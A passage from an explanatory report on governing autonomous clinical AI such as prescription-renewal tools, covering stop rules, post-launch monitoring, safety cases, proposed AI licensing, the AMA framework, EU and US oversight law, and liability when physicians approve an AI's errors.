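A stop rule should state in advance which results trigger it, who acts on them and what happens to the tool. If the hospital waits until something goes wrong to decide this, the decision may fall to people who bought the tool or whose budget depends on it. Liu and Liu propose three responses, which a hospital could match to the size of the problem. It can withhold a single action when something the action requires, such as a recent blood test, is missing. It can downgrade the tool, for example from A3 to A2 on their scale, so that a physician must release each renewal. Or it can suspend the tool.

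Downgrading a tool so that physicians must approve its decisions doesn't suit every fault, because automation bias may lead them to approve many of its mistakes. If an update has made one prescription renewal in five wrong, it is safer to suspend the tool or return to the previous version.

Physicians then have to do the work themselves, and at three minutes each, 200 renewals take ten hours of their time a day. If a hospital has given those hours to other duties, suspending the tool will leave patients without medicine, so managers will be tempted to keep a faulty tool running. Physicians may also lose the skills they need to take over. According to HIT Consultant (2026), 88% of physicians in a 2026 survey were worried about losing skills because of AI, and those in their first ten years of practice were the most worried. A hospital could switch the tool off for a day every few months to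 check whether staff can still manage the queue. It could also arrange for pharmacists to give short emergency supplies while physicians catch up.

#### How often hospitals monitor

Perhaps few hospitals are doing any of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of clinical AI projects in which none of 12 studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing.

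This finding is worrying but not strong. Yesil's short summary doesn't name the review or explain how it selected the 12 studies. A study can also omit monitoring that took place, especially if the researchers finished writing soon after launch. The finding therefore doesn't support the headline's implication that hospitals in general have no oversight. A buyer should still ask to see the monitoring plan, because published studies of a tool may not contain one.

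### Proposed rules for granting authority

According to the book chapter *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), most academic medical centres designed their AI rules for tools that give advice. Those rules cover how to validate a model's output and show it to a clinician, but not how to govern software that updates a medication list or submits a request to an insurer. Three proposals published in 2026 address this gap and differ mainly in who decides that a tool is ready.

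#### A safety case for each use

Liu and Liu propose that an organisation write two documents. An "automation scope of practice" records what the tool may do and under what conditions. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from the place where the tool will be used, and lists the remaining risks. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. The main advantage is that a developer or hospital has to argue that a particular use is safe, instead of completing a general checklist of good practices.

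For levothyroxine, the scope of practice might allow renewals at an unchanged dose for adults with a normal thyroid test in the past year. The safety case would contain the results of the silent trial, the error rate on the renewals the tool handles itself, the number of cases without a severe error, and the stop rules. It would also have to state that 10,000 cases without a severe error do not rule out a severe error rate of 2 in 10,000.

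The weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want the system approved. A hospital can partly correct for this by having an independent reviewer look for flaws in the argument and giving that reviewer the power to refuse approval. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their own proposal needs independent tests of whether it is practical, how much work it creates and how it affects care.

#### A licence

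Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in JAMA on April 29, 2026, that autonomous AI be licensed, more like a doctor. Their proposal covers "agents that make care determinations independently, without per-case clinician review" (quoted in Hodges, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, 2026). They consider the existing federal rules for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems", according to Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026). Emanuel also co-wrote the separate JAMA essay on autonomous AI.

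Bergman explained the process in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in a clinic under supervision, as new doctors do during residency, with clinicians reviewing its cases. If it performed well enough over a set number of patients, it would receive a one- or two-year licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting. It would have to refer anything serious or outside that range to a person.

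Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, and its certification would bind the states. Hospitals would still have to test each tool on their own patients. Bergman cites Epic's sepsis model as proof that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results locally.

The exams are probably the least useful part of this proposal, because systems that score well on exams don't reliably perform well in real use. Most of the relevant evidence would have to come from the supervised period, but Bergman does not say in the interview how many patients it should include. By the rule of three, even if 1,000 patients had no severe events, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would be far too high for routine refills.

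The comparison with doctors also has limits. A doctor who passes an exam in June will have much the same knowledge in July, but a developer can change a model overnight at every clinic that uses it. A model can also be tested on 30,000 cases, more than anyone could give a doctor before residency. A licensing office could therefore require every new version to be tested on large, secret sets of cases, as well as on exams written for people.

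In Bergman's example, an AI's first licence might allow it to take a patient's history and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposed an earlier version of this licensing idea, partly in response to a bill in Congress that would let AI prescribe without human approval. According to Penn LDI's summary, regulators could suspend or revoke a model's licence and would publish a database of models they had disciplined. The database would help hospitals more than a private warning to the developer, because when one hospital found a fault, others could check for it the same day.

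#### The American Medical Association's four questions

The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents in October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, explains that its main principle is that an agent should perform clinical functions only if evidence supports it and its performance stays high. The framework's four questions cover which tasks the agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does.

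The AMA has moved some way from simply insisting that physicians stay in the loop, because a rule that lets agents earn authority through evidence implies that some could earn it. But it rejects licensing them as doctors. In its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, published after the framework, the answer is "Not AI". The dispute is partly about status, since a hospital could require the exams, supervised period and renewals that Bergman and colleagues propose and call the result a permit instead of a license.

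The disagreement over who decides is more important. Under the safety case, the hospital or developer argues for its own tool, whereas under the licensing proposal, a federal office has to be satisfied before any hospital can proceed. A hospital knows its own patients and laboratories best, but it can't test every version of every model, and it may be under pressure to save money. It would be sensible for a national body to test the model and for the hospital to test its use, since neither can do the other's job well. Until such a body exists, hospitals have to rely on their own tests, pooled results and whatever information developers will share.

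### Legal requirements for human oversight

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) concludes that the Act bars systems that support clinical decisions from working fully autonomously and requires physicians to oversee them.

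The article is less strict than this suggests. It requires oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, by people who can disregard or reverse its output and stop the system. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A refill tool with a human on the loop could therefore arguably comply, if that person had the time, information and authority to step in. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to a year.

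EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing if those decisions affect them significantly, with exceptions such as explicit consent. An AI that refuses a renewal or a claim seems more likely to violate this rule than one that approves it.

#### The United States

No general federal rule in the United States requires a person to approve each clinical decision an AI makes. State laws vary, and their clearest requirements for human involvement apply to insurance. Texas's SB 815 requires an appropriately qualified person to make any decision that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental, and it allows the state to audit insurers' use of AI, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. California also prohibits insurers from using AI to deny coverage,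 while Utah allows AI to prescribe some drugs. States were considering more than 250 bills on health care AI when Penn LDI interviewed Bergman.

Laws like the one in Texas let insurers automate approvals. This division of work is reasonable if wrongly refusing care does more harm than wrongly paying for it. As with WISeR's refusals, though, the state will learn more from auditing how often reviewers disagree with the AI than from checking that a named person signed every refusal.

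Professional rules can require a human even when AI law does not. James Hennessy, a lawyer quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive, says licensed professionals must still provide professional medical services and answer to state boards. A hospital that delegates decisions to AI outside a scheme like Utah's could therefore expose its physicians to discipline even if no patient is harmed.

### Who is liable when a reviewer approves an AI's error

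Medical liability usually depends on fault, so a court asks whether the physician fell below the accepted standard of care. A physician who approves a wrong renewal has made a decision and is an obvious person to sue. The hospital may also be liable if it gave the physician too little time, and the developer if the software was defective. Hennessy says there isn't yet enough case law to know how courts will divide the blame.

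Giorgetti and colleagues describe how a physician could take too much of the blame for an AI's mistake. In their example, a clinic buys an AI that outperforms people and asks its physicians only to check the output. Because checking is quicker than making a full assessment, the clinic also gives them more patients. The physicians soon have no time to think, so they accept whatever the AI recommends. When it makes a mistake, the physician who approved it takes blame that partly belongs to the clinic or the manufacturer. Giorgetti and colleagues call this physician a "liability sponge", a phrase from Elish and Hwang.

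In the invented example, a physician who approved all 10,000 of the tool's renewals without reading them would be formally responsible for about 100 errors, five of them severe. The hospital could blame the physician, but patients would be no safer than if the tool had acted alone. Liability rules can therefore give hospitals a reason to keep a reviewer who doesn't improve decisions, and give developers less reason to fix their products.

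Bressman and colleagues would shift liability to the developer as autonomy grows. In Penn LDI's summary of their proposal, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for a model with a restricted licence or a higher-risk function, and the developer would be liable for one that acts more independently on lower-risk tasks. This matches liability to control fairly well, but not perfectly. If the tool renews a wrong dose because the hospital failed to connect it to the laboratory system, the developer could be liable for an error it could not have prevented.

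A new EU directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, even if nobody proves negligence. An injured patient will still have to show that the software was defective, which may be difficult if a model gives a different answer each time.

The AMA published its own liability framework on October 29, 2026. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework sets out how physicians, developers and others should share responsibility for AI's decisions and failures. The association has an interest in the answer, because its members are the people patients usually sue. In the survey HIT Consultant describes, physicians ranked a clear liability framework as their highest regulatory priority.

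A hospital can settle some of these questions by contract before it delegates anything. It can have the developer agree to pay for harm caused by faults in the model, and ask its malpractice insurer to confirm that the policy covers decisions no physician approved. It should also keep a record of which version of the tool made each decision, what information the tool had, and how long any reviewer spent on the case. If a reviewer had three seconds per renewal, that record would be good evidence that the hospital's staffing was at fault, and not only the physician.
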